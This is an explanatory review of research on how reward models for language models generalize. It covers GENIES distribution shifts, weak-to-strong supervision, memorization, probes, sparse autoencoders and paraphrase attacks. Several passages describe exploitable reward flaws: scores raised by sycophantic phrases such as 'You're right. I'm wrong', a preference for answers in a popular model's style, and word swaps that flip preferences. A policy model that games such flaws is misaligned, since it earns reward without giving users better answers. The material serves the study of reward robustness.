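In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 tests, which they call distribution shifts. Each pairs a training dataset with a deliberately different test dataset. They attached reward heads to LLaMA models of 3 to 30 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, and trained them on about 650 examples at a time.

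The shifts fall into eight categories. In six of them, the test data is very different from the training data but isn't designed to mislead the model. For example, it may require another skill or contain harder problems. The 30-billion-parameter model did well on many of these. After training on Python programming, it chose the right answer to 84% of US history questions. On a modified version of Python, it reached 96% of the accuracy of a copy trained on that version. Wang and colleagues' reward models later generalized in a similar way, learning to judge chatbot replies from votes on mathematics answers.

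Transfer from easy problems to hard ones was more mixed. A reward model trained on easy pattern-completion puzzles chose correctly on 75% of much harder ones. For other tasks, Clymer and colleagues reported the gain over a baseline, the base model without preference training, which picks the answer with the higher average log probability per token. On everyday requests, the published gains imply that training on easy examples raised accuracy on hard ones from about 65% to about 80%. On programming, a reward model trained on easy problems did slightly worse than the baseline on hard ones.

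Training in English also helped with Spanish. A reward model trained on general instructions and multiple-choice questions was about 85% accurate at judging Spanish answers, by the same calculation, compared with about 70% for the baseline.

These results show that reward models can apply what they have learned to harder problems and another language, but not whether they have learned the intended concept. The baseline's 70% indicates that the better Spanish answer was usually also the more probable text, so a substitute such as "sounds like a normal, competent reply" could transfer just as well.

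### When the right answer is an unusual one

The two remaining categories were designed to separate the concepts. One tests for superficial cues such as length. The other tests for what Clymer and colleagues call unwanted personas, meaning answers a typical person on the internet might give but the instruction does not ask for.

One of the persona tests offers a reward for disobedience. In a simplified version, the prompt is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, with a note that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The right answer is "dog" and the wrong one is "DOG". A reward model built on LLaMA-30B and trained on mathematics chose the right answer in 45.6% of such pairs, slightly below chance. A copy trained on this kind of pair chose correctly in 91.9%. The base model could evidently support the distinction, although the copy may have learned some of it from its training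 pairs.

The table gives this result and four others for the same base model, as percentages of correct choices.

| Training data | What the right answer must do | Reward model | Baseline | Copy trained on the tested kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Ignore a reward for disobeying | 45.6 | 48.3 | 91.9 |
| US history | Be unhelpful, as requested | 12.4 | 13.8 | 100.0 |
| Python code | Be wrong, as requested | 42.4 | 18.4 | 95.2 |
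| Pattern puzzles | Avoid a common human reasoning error | 13.2 | 36.8 | 100.0 |
| Pattern puzzles | Avoid sycophantic agreement | 94.4 | 51.6 | 96.8 |

Scores of 12% and 13% are stronger evidence of a substitute than a score near 50%. The reward model trained on history almost always preferred a helpful answer, even when the instruction asked for an unhelpful one. In its training data, the helpful answers were also the obedient ones. The last row, however, is a clear success.

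Reward models tended to fail where the baseline failed, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies across the 69 shifts. The reward model built on LLaMA-30B agreed with the baseline, which picks the answer the base model assigns the higher probability, in 70% of test pairs. It picked the answer that followed the instruction in only 66%.

This is surprising, because a new reward head has no built-in preference for probable text. Clymer and colleagues considered whether it had learned one from the training data, where the better answer was often also the more probable. If so, the overlap in mistakes should have been greatest where probability worked best as a shortcut in training, but the correlation was only 0.2. Their other suggestion is that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, are more prominent inside the model, though they describe their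 evidence for this as weak. It fits the earlier derivation, in which gradient descent gives more weight to whichever concept the hidden state represents more strongly. When they trained on datasets in which the right answer was usually the less probable one, the correlation with the baseline disappeared, so the labels can override the effect.

Larger base models helped with the six categories of broad change. They did not improve average performance on the two categories designed to catch substitutes, and their mistakes overlapped more with the baseline's as model size increased. The pessimists would expect this, but the models covered only a tenfold range of sizes and are much weaker than current ones.

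The researchers then chose 15 difficult shifts and compared ordinary fine-tuning with methods that read the model's internal activity more directly. The best of these, mass mean shift, averages the activity for good answers and for bad ones, then scores a new answer by how closely its activity aligns with the difference between the two averages. Its average gain over the baseline was 12% of the attainable accuracy, compared with 4% for fine-tuning and a maximum possible gain of 48%. The comparison somewhat favors the alternatives because the researchers picked shifts on which fine-tuning did badly. Mass mean shift was still close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts.

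Mass mean shift had its largest advantage when the better answers were short in training and long in the test. The published gains imply that the fine-tuned reward model got nearly every test pair wrong, while mass mean shift got about 60% right. Mass mean shift had mostly stopped rewarding short answers but had not learned to recognize good ones.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

GENIES changes the questions but keeps the training labels largely correct. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses unreliable labels instead. To study what will happen when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, it replaces the fallible human with a small language model.

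They first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. A much larger model, the student, then trained on the small model's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures where the student ends up between the two:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

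With a weak model at 60%, a student at 62% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 2/20, or 10%. A student that exactly copied the weak model would have a PGR of zero.

The students were models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when they were only a little larger than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open question.

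An extra loss term that reinforced the student models' own confident predictions raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size between teacher and student, but it did little for reward modeling. Training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modeling.

The best method for reward models was to train the student to write the conversations in the preference data before showing it any labels. The conversations included both preferred and rejected answers, so this training did not reveal which ones people preferred. It raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had received the same extra training. It probably helped by making relevant features more prominent, as instruction tuning seems to have done in Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments.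 Also stopping training at the best moment brought the PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment required correct labels.

The need for early stopping supports Christiano and colleagues' worry about the human simulator. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy measured against the correct labels often rose and then fell within one pass through the data, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Yet larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller students did, which is encouraging for the optimists.

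This result is less encouraging than it looks. Burns and colleagues warn that imitation may be a bigger problem with human supervisors, because a pretrained model can predict human mistakes more easily than those of a small language model. The "correct" labels in the reward modeling task were also human preferences, so a PGR of 100% would mean matching the labelers, including their seven wrong choices in the earlier example of 100 pairs.

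### Weak labels and a different dataset

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of test. They trained weak and strong reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same general purpose. Three datasets concerned helpfulness and three concerned harmlessness. In one set of experiments, the weak model was built on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and the strong model on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the other, both were built on models from the Qwen3 family.

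The table shows the accuracy of Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. "Original labels" are those that came with the dataset.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original labels | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| 8B, labels from the 1B model | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| 8B, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| 8B, labels from the 1B model, with anchoring | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

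The student in the second row beat its teacher on all three datasets, but on Anthropic Helpful it was only slightly better than chance. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic Helpful's original labels scored 72.6% there, about 18 points higher than the student. Weak labels account for 6.6 of those points, the difference between the second and third rows. The other 11.7 come from training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic Helpful, and would remain even with perfect labels.

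Averaged over all the combinations, changing the dataset lowered scores by 5.2 points, and the weak labels lowered them by another 1.2. More accurate labels of the same kind would therefore have removed the smaller of the two losses. A larger base model did not always help either. When trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 59.4%.

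A drop in accuracy between datasets is weaker evidence that a reward model learned a substitute than the failures in GENIES are, because these datasets may use different standards for a good answer. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 rather than from people. A reward model could learn HelpSteer3's standard perfectly and still score lower on a dataset that uses a different one.

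The last row of the table uses anchoring, a remedy Le and colleagues propose because they suspected that training on one dataset overwrites features that would have been useful on others. Anchoring adds a penalty when the student's hidden states move away from those of a frozen copy of the base model. Averaged over all combinations, it reduced the drop caused by weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2 but did not reduce the drop caused by changing datasets. The penalty had to be small because stronger versions kept the model from learning the task.

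Their results also show a weakness of PGR. In one Qwen3 experiment, the teacher scored 71.05%, the ceiling model 71.31%, and the anchored student 73.80%, which gives a PGR of more than 1,000%. When the gap between teacher and ceiling is this narrow, plain accuracy is more informative.

### What reward models memorize from a dataset

Some of what a reward model learns may be useful only within the dataset that taught it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such features by comparing how a reward model treats a preference pair it has trained on with how it treats the same pair when it has not. They define the memorization of a pair as

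$$M = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair in training data}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair left out}],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the person's choice. If $p$ averages 0.95 for models that trained on the pair and 0.55 for models that did not, then $M$ is 0.40, and the reward model knew the answer mostly by memory.

For each of two datasets, the researchers trained 25 reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B, excluding each user's pairs from the training data of five models. They then tested which properties of the answers and users predicted memorization.

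In the first dataset, PRISM, people from 38 countries compared answers from 21 language models. Which model had written an answer was one of the strongest predictors of whether people preferred it. The reward models' data did not include this information, but the reward models could infer it from style. They learned to favor answers in the style of models that people generally liked. When an answer from a less popular model won, reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it, in which case they had memorized the exception.

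Good models tend to write better answers, so recognizing their style is a reasonable way to guess which answer people preferred. It is a poor basis for a reward, though, because a policy could learn the style without improving its answers. Testing on held-out pairs from PRISM would not reveal this problem, because the same 21 models wrote those answers too.

One language model wrote all the answers in the second dataset, Community Alignment, so reward models could not use authorship as a shortcut. They did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a separate second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or choice of topics that would explain this, and concluded that the reward models had memorized a trait of this group. Different preferences among these users could also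 explain the result.

On unseen pairs in both datasets, the reward models relied too heavily on length and on whether the answer complied with the request. When a brief answer or a refusal was better, they learned the preference mainly by memorizing the pair. They also memorized many pairs in which the user strongly preferred one answer, although these should be the easiest to judge by a general rule. Widening the gap between the two answers' scores in such a pair lowers the Bradley-Terry loss with little risk, even if the model learns nothing new.

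These are correlations. The researchers also deliberately trained for three passes through the data, even though accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one, so ordinary reward models probably memorize less. A smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave the same pattern. The larger model memorized slightly more but did not do much better on unseen pairs.

### When training picks up the intended concept

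A few training pairs that separate the two concepts are often enough to change which one a reward model follows. When Clymer and colleagues replaced about six of 650 training examples with examples of the kind being tested, accuracy changed completely on most of the shifts they examined. Length was an exception. A reward model trained mostly on pairs in which the shorter answer won still favored short answers when the longer answer won in 10% of the pairs. Its training loss fell almost to zero, so it had probably memorized those pairs individually, much as the reward models trained on PRISM did.

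The base model also needs enough pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They froze each checkpoint, trained a reward head on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family, and measured accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness.

The earliest copies, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, were less accurate than their teacher. Accuracy then rose past the teacher's and leveled off. It closely followed how well a linear probe trained on correct labels could read the same preferences from the hidden states, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. The probe's performance predicted the copies' accuracy better than the model's text-prediction loss did. This close match is partly expected because a reward head on a frozen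 model is also a linear readout and differs from the probe mainly in its labels. Still, the experiment shows that the same weak labels can fail with one base model and succeed with a later version of it.

Yao and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified student that has to find a single correct direction $v_*$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. With a random start and a sufficiently difficult concept, it makes essentially no progress even if the labels are correct. Suppose instead that pretraining has already brought it within a certain angle of $v_*$, whose cosine is $\tau$. If the teacher is good enough and the learning rate small enough, its direction $w_T$ after $T$ steps satisfies, for large $d$,

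$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_T - v_*\|^2 \;\lesssim\; a^T(2-2\tau) + (1-a^T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right), \qquad a = 1 - \frac{\delta\mu}{d}.$$

The first term is the initial error, which shrinks with training. The second is the error that training cannot remove. It depends on the step size $\delta$, the noise in the gradients $G$ and the teacher's bias $\phi$, while $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss pulls the student toward the correct direction. Doubling the teacher's bias quadruples its contribution to the second term.

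The theorem bounds the student's error without comparing it to the teacher's. In this model, the teacher's own direction fits its labels perfectly, so a student that trains long enough should end up with the same direction. In the researchers' simulations, the error of students with a good start quickly fell below the teacher's, then slowly rose back toward it. Burns and colleagues' reward models similarly got worse with too much training.

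Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze how training finds the right feature when a reward combines several. They represent a prompt and its answer as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and the true reward as a sum over tasks,

$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^*(\theta_k \cdot x),$$

in which each task depends on $x$ only through one direction $\theta_k$. One task might be accuracy and another politeness.

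The theory makes three main assumptions. First, pretraining has given the strong model a small, $s$-dimensional subspace for each task that contains the correct direction, $\theta_k$, but has not identified that direction. Second, the weak teacher is a specialist that has already learned one task nearly correctly. Third, the strong model generates its own training examples, almost all of which lie in the subspace for that task. The theory also requires technical conditions, including that the target task's reward is the same for $x$ and $-x$.

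The main theorem is that, under these conditions, a constant fraction of the strong model's neurons for the target task come to point almost exactly along $\theta_k$. The number of steps needed is proportional to $s^{3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the full dimension $d$. In the researchers' simulation, $d$ was 1,024 and $s$ was 128, so $s^{3/2}$ is about 1,450. They estimate that ordinary fine-tuning, with examples drawn from the whole space, would need on the order of 100 million steps. The theorem makes precise the optimists' idea that selecting a concept takes few training steps once pretraining has narrowed the choice.

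The strong model also keeps its features for the other tasks if it has enough neurons for each. Ordinary fine-tuning can destroy these features, even with correct labels for the target task, because neurons for related tasks turn toward the target's direction. In the simulation, such neurons reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the target, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, since the two procedures also differ in the examples they use and how they transform the labels.

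The student's error in finding $\theta_k$ cannot be guaranteed to fall below the teacher's, so the student "surpasses" its teacher by keeping abilities the teacher never had, not by correcting the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher had learned what raters approve of instead of what is correct, the theorem would describe an efficient way for the student to learn the same thing.

Awano and Suzuki also leave out the final layer, which combines the network's features into a score. They point out that fitting this layer to the specialist teacher's labels by a standard method would push the weights on every other task toward zero, because those labels contain no information about the other tasks. The strong model's reward would then no longer depend on politeness, even though the model would still represent it.

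## What reward models read from the base model's representations

In Awano and Suzuki's theory, a reward model can represent politeness but give it no weight in the score. Researchers cannot use scores alone to distinguish this model from one that never represented politeness, so they also inspect the hidden states. Some experiments show which distinctions a base model's hidden states contain before any preference training. In others, researchers remove a distinction from a finished reward model and measure how much the score changes.

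### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the hidden state, like the reward head. If a probe trained to separate true from false answers also works on new ones, the hidden states contain something that correlates with truth, which might be the answer's length or the question's difficulty. Researchers therefore run controls, such as training the same probe on shuffled labels or giving a classifier only the visible text. Passing these controls shows that the information is available, but the reward may still not depend on it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

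A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers represents far more than 4,096 concepts, so each number plays a part in many of them. The SAE redescribes the hidden state $h$ as a much longer list of features $z$, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

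ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes active features. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a name, such as "bold text".

To test whether the reward depends on an SAE feature, a researcher can set that feature to zero, rebuild the hidden state, run the rest of the network and see how the score changes. But the reconstruction always loses some information, the feature's name is a guess based on examples, and several features may share one concept, so removing a single feature can leave most of the concept's effect in place.

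### Reward models built on frozen hidden states

A reward head on a frozen language model is a probe for people's preferences. Its accuracy shows how well those preferences can be predicted from the model's existing representations.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built such reward models on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Using public SAEs, they picked the 128 features most often active on preferred answers compared with rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. They then measured how far each hidden state pointed in each feature's direction, and trained a small network on the resulting 256 numbers. With about 1,000 training examples per dataset, the Gemma 2 9B version was tested against reward models they had fine-tuned from the same base model. It beat all of them on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and most of them on two safety datasets.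 The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, so the comparison does not cover training all the weights.

The researchers also gave the reward head other inputs from the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Directions of 256 selected features | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
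| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

Selecting the right features added only 1.4 to 2.9 points over random directions, so the difference between good and bad answers in these datasets must affect a large part of the hidden state, as a general difference in tone or wording might. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that the reward head detects truthfulness or safety.

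Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, instead used the hidden states of the model that writes the answer. Their reward, SWIFT, takes two weighted sums of the hidden states from all layers at each token $t$. One gives a reward $r_t$ and the other an importance $g_t$ between 0 and 1, and the final score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

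SWIFT was trained on whether solutions were correct, not on people's preferences. It was then used for best-of-N selection on MATH, a set of competition problems, with three generating models and up to 64 solutions per problem. SWIFT, which has at most about 300,000 parameters, picked a correct solution 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 51.1% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on solutions from the same generating models. On the easier GSM8K problems, the figures were 89.0% and 88.4%.

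In a preliminary test, a linear classifier distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with about 80% accuracy at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Early layers mostly process surface features, so the classifier may have been detecting something like the difficulty of the problem. But difficulty can't explain SWIFT's success in best-of-N selection, because all the candidates answer the same problem.

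In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models before and after preference training to see what that training adds to the hidden states. They used about 95,000 preference pairs to turn the models into ordinary scalar reward models, then froze them. Two large language models rated the answers in 9,400 pairs for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. A separate linear probe learned to predict the rating for each criterion, and the reward was the average of the five predictions. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks.

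| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, after preference training | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| Five probes, without preference training | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Five probes, after preference training | 66.0 | 68.1 |

Preference training improved the probes by only 1.3 and 2.1 points, so most of the information they used was already readable in Qwen3. The probes' lead over the scalar head is harder to interpret, because the probes were trained on ratings, which contain information that the preference labels lack. Using five separate probes made little difference, since a single probe trained on the average rating scored 65.9% and 67.0%.

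Wang and colleagues also had a language model damage 200 good answers, one quality at a time. Each probe's score fell most when the edits targeted the quality it measures, but the size of the drop varied greatly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the clarity edits lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86. The accuracy edits lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15, and the other scores by less. The accuracy edits therefore lowered the final reward by at most 0.15, while the clarity edits lowered it by about 0.36 through the clarity and compliance scores alone. The clarity edits may have been more severe. Still, this reward model detected inaccuracy in 88% of the damaged answers and penalized it only lightly.

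### Whether hidden states contain more than the model's answers

A reward head on a frozen model would be especially useful if hidden states contained knowledge that the model's answers do not show. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported evidence that they do in *Correctness Is a Direction*. Using 50 labeled questions, they averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay in that direction, much as Clymer and colleagues' mass mean shift does. On Gemma 2 2B, this method picked the right answer to 66.5% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, compared with 44.4% when picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Across five models, the gains were up to 32 points on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and between 38 and 52 points on TruthfulQA.

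Comparisons between a model's outputs and its hidden states can depend on how researchers measure the outputs. A correct answer may have a low probability because it is long or oddly worded, so comparing answer probabilities understates what the model could report if asked. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used a stronger baseline, the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. This baseline predicted the model's failures with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a probe on the hidden states reached 0.58 to 0.72. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted failures better than either, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. The probe may therefore mostly detect questions that are hard for every model.

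Visible text can also explain a probe's success. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text matches or beats probes on the hidden states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 points over features of the prompt. The paper argues that a small gain is to be expected because correctness depends partly on facts about the world, which the model need not represent. By contrast, the hidden states must encode whether the model will refuse, because the model itself determines that.

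Some hidden knowledge survives strict controls. In one task from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, an ant moves around a grid and the model judges whether a proposed final position is correct. The position alone gives no clue to the answer. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, both were close to chance. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found a much larger gap. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified which capabilities a request requires with 94.0% accuracy, while the model reached 68.0% when asked directly. But the probes had learned the classification scheme from training data, while the model had seen only four examples.

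A reward head, then, probably could not judge facts much better than the base model does when asked directly. The large gains on TruthfulQA still matter, because a reward model could inherit popular misconceptions. If hidden states separate misconceptions from truth even when the model's output favors the misconception, preference training could teach the reward head to use that difference. However, the direction that Armstrong and colleagues found for science questions did not work on TruthfulQA, and in two of three models it was nearly at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction. Teaching a reward head to recognize correct science answers may therefore not teach it to reject misconceptions. Random directions also gave 90.7% accuracy on Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA pairs, so the true and false answers may differ in wording as well as in truth.

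### Features that raise and lower the score

Finding a concept in the hidden states doesn't show that the score depends on it. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) looked for the features that affect the score of a reward model built on GPT-J, an older language model with about 7 billion parameters. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features each, and studied the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score differences. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate each feature's effect and then removed only the top 300.

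One feature was active on "I don't know", and removing that phrase from a preferred answer raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. Features for parts of web addresses also lowered the score, and a made-up web address scored worse than an irrelevant statement about Paris. Other features raised the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer improved its score, and telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong" improved it a lot. Many features looked more sensible, such as those for staying on topic and using correct grammar.

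Removing the features reduced these effects but usually did not eliminate them, so the SAEs had captured only part of the mechanism. Riggs and Brinkmann also found features for film titles and famous names that seemed important, but could not use them to change the score of new text.

One reader objected that the features were very superficial and asked whether preference learning is that crude. Another blamed the weakness of GPT-J and doubted that a reward model for ChatGPT would have the same faults. A third counted phrases in the training data and found that web addresses appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 examples and only in the preferred one in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The base model may have supplied the concept of a web address, but penalizing web addresses fit most of these labels. A stronger base model might learn what distinguishes the 199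 exceptions. Riggs agreed that this reward model separated preferred from rejected answers poorly.

Another commenter asked whether the SAEs were necessary, since developers already find such faults by reading high-scoring answers and editing them. Riggs replied that SAEs help isolate causes. Someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also remove a full stop that was raising the score, and the SAE would show this.

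Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself, which they call SARM. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model and discarded all the layers above it. They then froze the part of the SAE that computes the features and trained the lower layers together with a reward head, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The score is

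$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

so each feature's contribution is simply its activity times its weight. GPT-4o named the features from the texts on which they were active. A feature for calculations and programming had a positive weight, and features for offensive language and harmful advice had negative ones. The names are only approximate. One feature that GPT-4o called "ethical considerations" was also active on the phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

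SARM, which has 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 72.2% scored by the 70-billion-parameter reward model from Malik and colleagues. The score fell to 68.4% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the features learned from the base model's hidden states with a random layer of the same size. The learned features helped mainly with spotting answers to a slightly different question, where accuracy rose by 7.8 points, and with scoring several correct answers consistently, where it rose by 14.7. They helped least in the subjects where a base model's knowledge should matter most, with factual accuracy rising by 2.8 points and mathematics falling by 0.6.

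### Suppressing the features for formatting

Formatting makes a good test because the same words should receive about the same score in Markdown and in plain text. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, some on the pretrained-only version and some on the instruction-tuned one. They had a language model write 500 answers in both formats and compared the two versions using public SAEs trained on the pretrained model. They ranked the SAE features by how much more active they were on the Markdown versions and how consistent that difference was. Then they set the top ten features to zero while the reward models scored new answers.

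They tested the result on RM-Bench, where each prompt comes with right and wrong answers in several styles. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the wrong answer does in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. The table shows the average accuracy of the six reward models.

| Change to the reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
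| Ten formatting features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Average formatting difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

Suppressing ten features raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 7.3 points and lowered it on Easy pairs by 5.1, which shows that the score had depended on these features. Accuracy on Normal pairs fell by only about one point. The gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank from 42 points to about 30, so most of the dependence on style remained. Some of the remaining dependence is presumably on length, which also varies between RM-Bench's styles.

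The last row shows results for a cruder method, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the hidden states. Two of the reward models then strongly favored plain answers, and the others fell to near chance on most pairs. The average difference evidently includes much of the information that the reward models use to judge content. SAEs separate formatting from content better, though not perfectly.

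Sun and colleagues then took the features found in one reward model, from the Skywork series, and suppressed them in the other five. Hard accuracy rose in all five. In the Tulu reward model it rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. The Tulu model relied more heavily on these features and apparently used them partly to judge content. The six reward models thus share representations of formatting from their base model but weight them differently.

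### Features that fail under paraphrase

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines small changes that reverse a reward model's preference without changing which answer is better. The researchers used gradients to find the words that most affected the score, then had GPT-4o replace them with synonyms until the preference flipped. They also added a warning to the better answer and a reassuring phrase to the worse one. Two of the reward models came from Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so accurate models built on strong base models are also vulnerable to rewording.

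The researchers blame "unstable features", which predict preferences in ordinary data but shift when the wording changes. To find them, they trained a classifier to tell altered pairs from the originals. On paraphrased safety conversations, with the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was 50.9% accurate using raw hidden states, which is about chance, and 94.6% accurate using SAE features.

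The SAE computes its features from the same hidden states, so it didn't add information. The difference may be partly due to when the averaging happens. Both classifiers used averages over all the tokens in an answer. Averaging raw hidden states can cancel out a signal that appears on only a few tokens, while the SAE picks out such signals before the averaging. The altered answers also contain GPT-4o's wording, so the classifier may partly detect that wording rather than the features that reversed the preference.

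Attempts to repair the scores suggest that the features that fail under paraphrase are hard to isolate, probably because many of them also carry information that the reward model needs to judge correctly. Suppressing the features that became too active restored the right preference in 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered pairs from 100% to 85.8% and on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%. In the Skywork model built on Qwen3-4B, RewardBench 2 accuracy fell from 83.0% to 59.6%. A learned correction to the score reduced accuracy less. In the Llama-based model, it restored only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs but 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases.

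### Why implicit reward models depend on particular words

The experiments so far used reward models with reward heads. Razin and colleagues investigated why implicit reward models usually generalize worse than these, even when both start from the same base model and learn from the same data.

One explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task. Its score depends on the probability of the answer, so perhaps it has to learn to write correct answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues proved that it does not. Suppose an implicit reward model must score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin of at least $\delta$. It can do so even if

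$$\pi(\text{correct}) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})\, e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

For example, with a margin of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the bound is about 7.4 times the original probability. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the implicit reward model can judge answers perfectly and still write a correct one only about seven times in a billion.

They confirmed this with a puzzle about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model trained from the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B reached 99.3% accuracy on new pairs of routes, slightly above the 98.0% of a reward model with a head, but the implicit model could not write a single correct route.

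Their own explanation is that implicit reward models depend more on the particular tokens in an answer. A simplified case shows how. Suppose that every answer is a single token, that training holds the hidden states fixed, and that the only preference pair favors "Yes" over "No" for prompt $x$. One step of gradient descent on a reward head changes the gap between the scores of "Sure" and "Nope" for another prompt $x'$ by

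$$\eta g\,(h_{x,\text{Yes}} - h_{x,\text{No}}) \cdot (h_{x',\text{Sure}} - h_{x',\text{Nope}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive number that depends on the current loss. If the base model represents agreement in a similar way whatever the wording, this product is positive. The reward head then learns to prefer "Sure" from an example that contained only "Yes" and "No".

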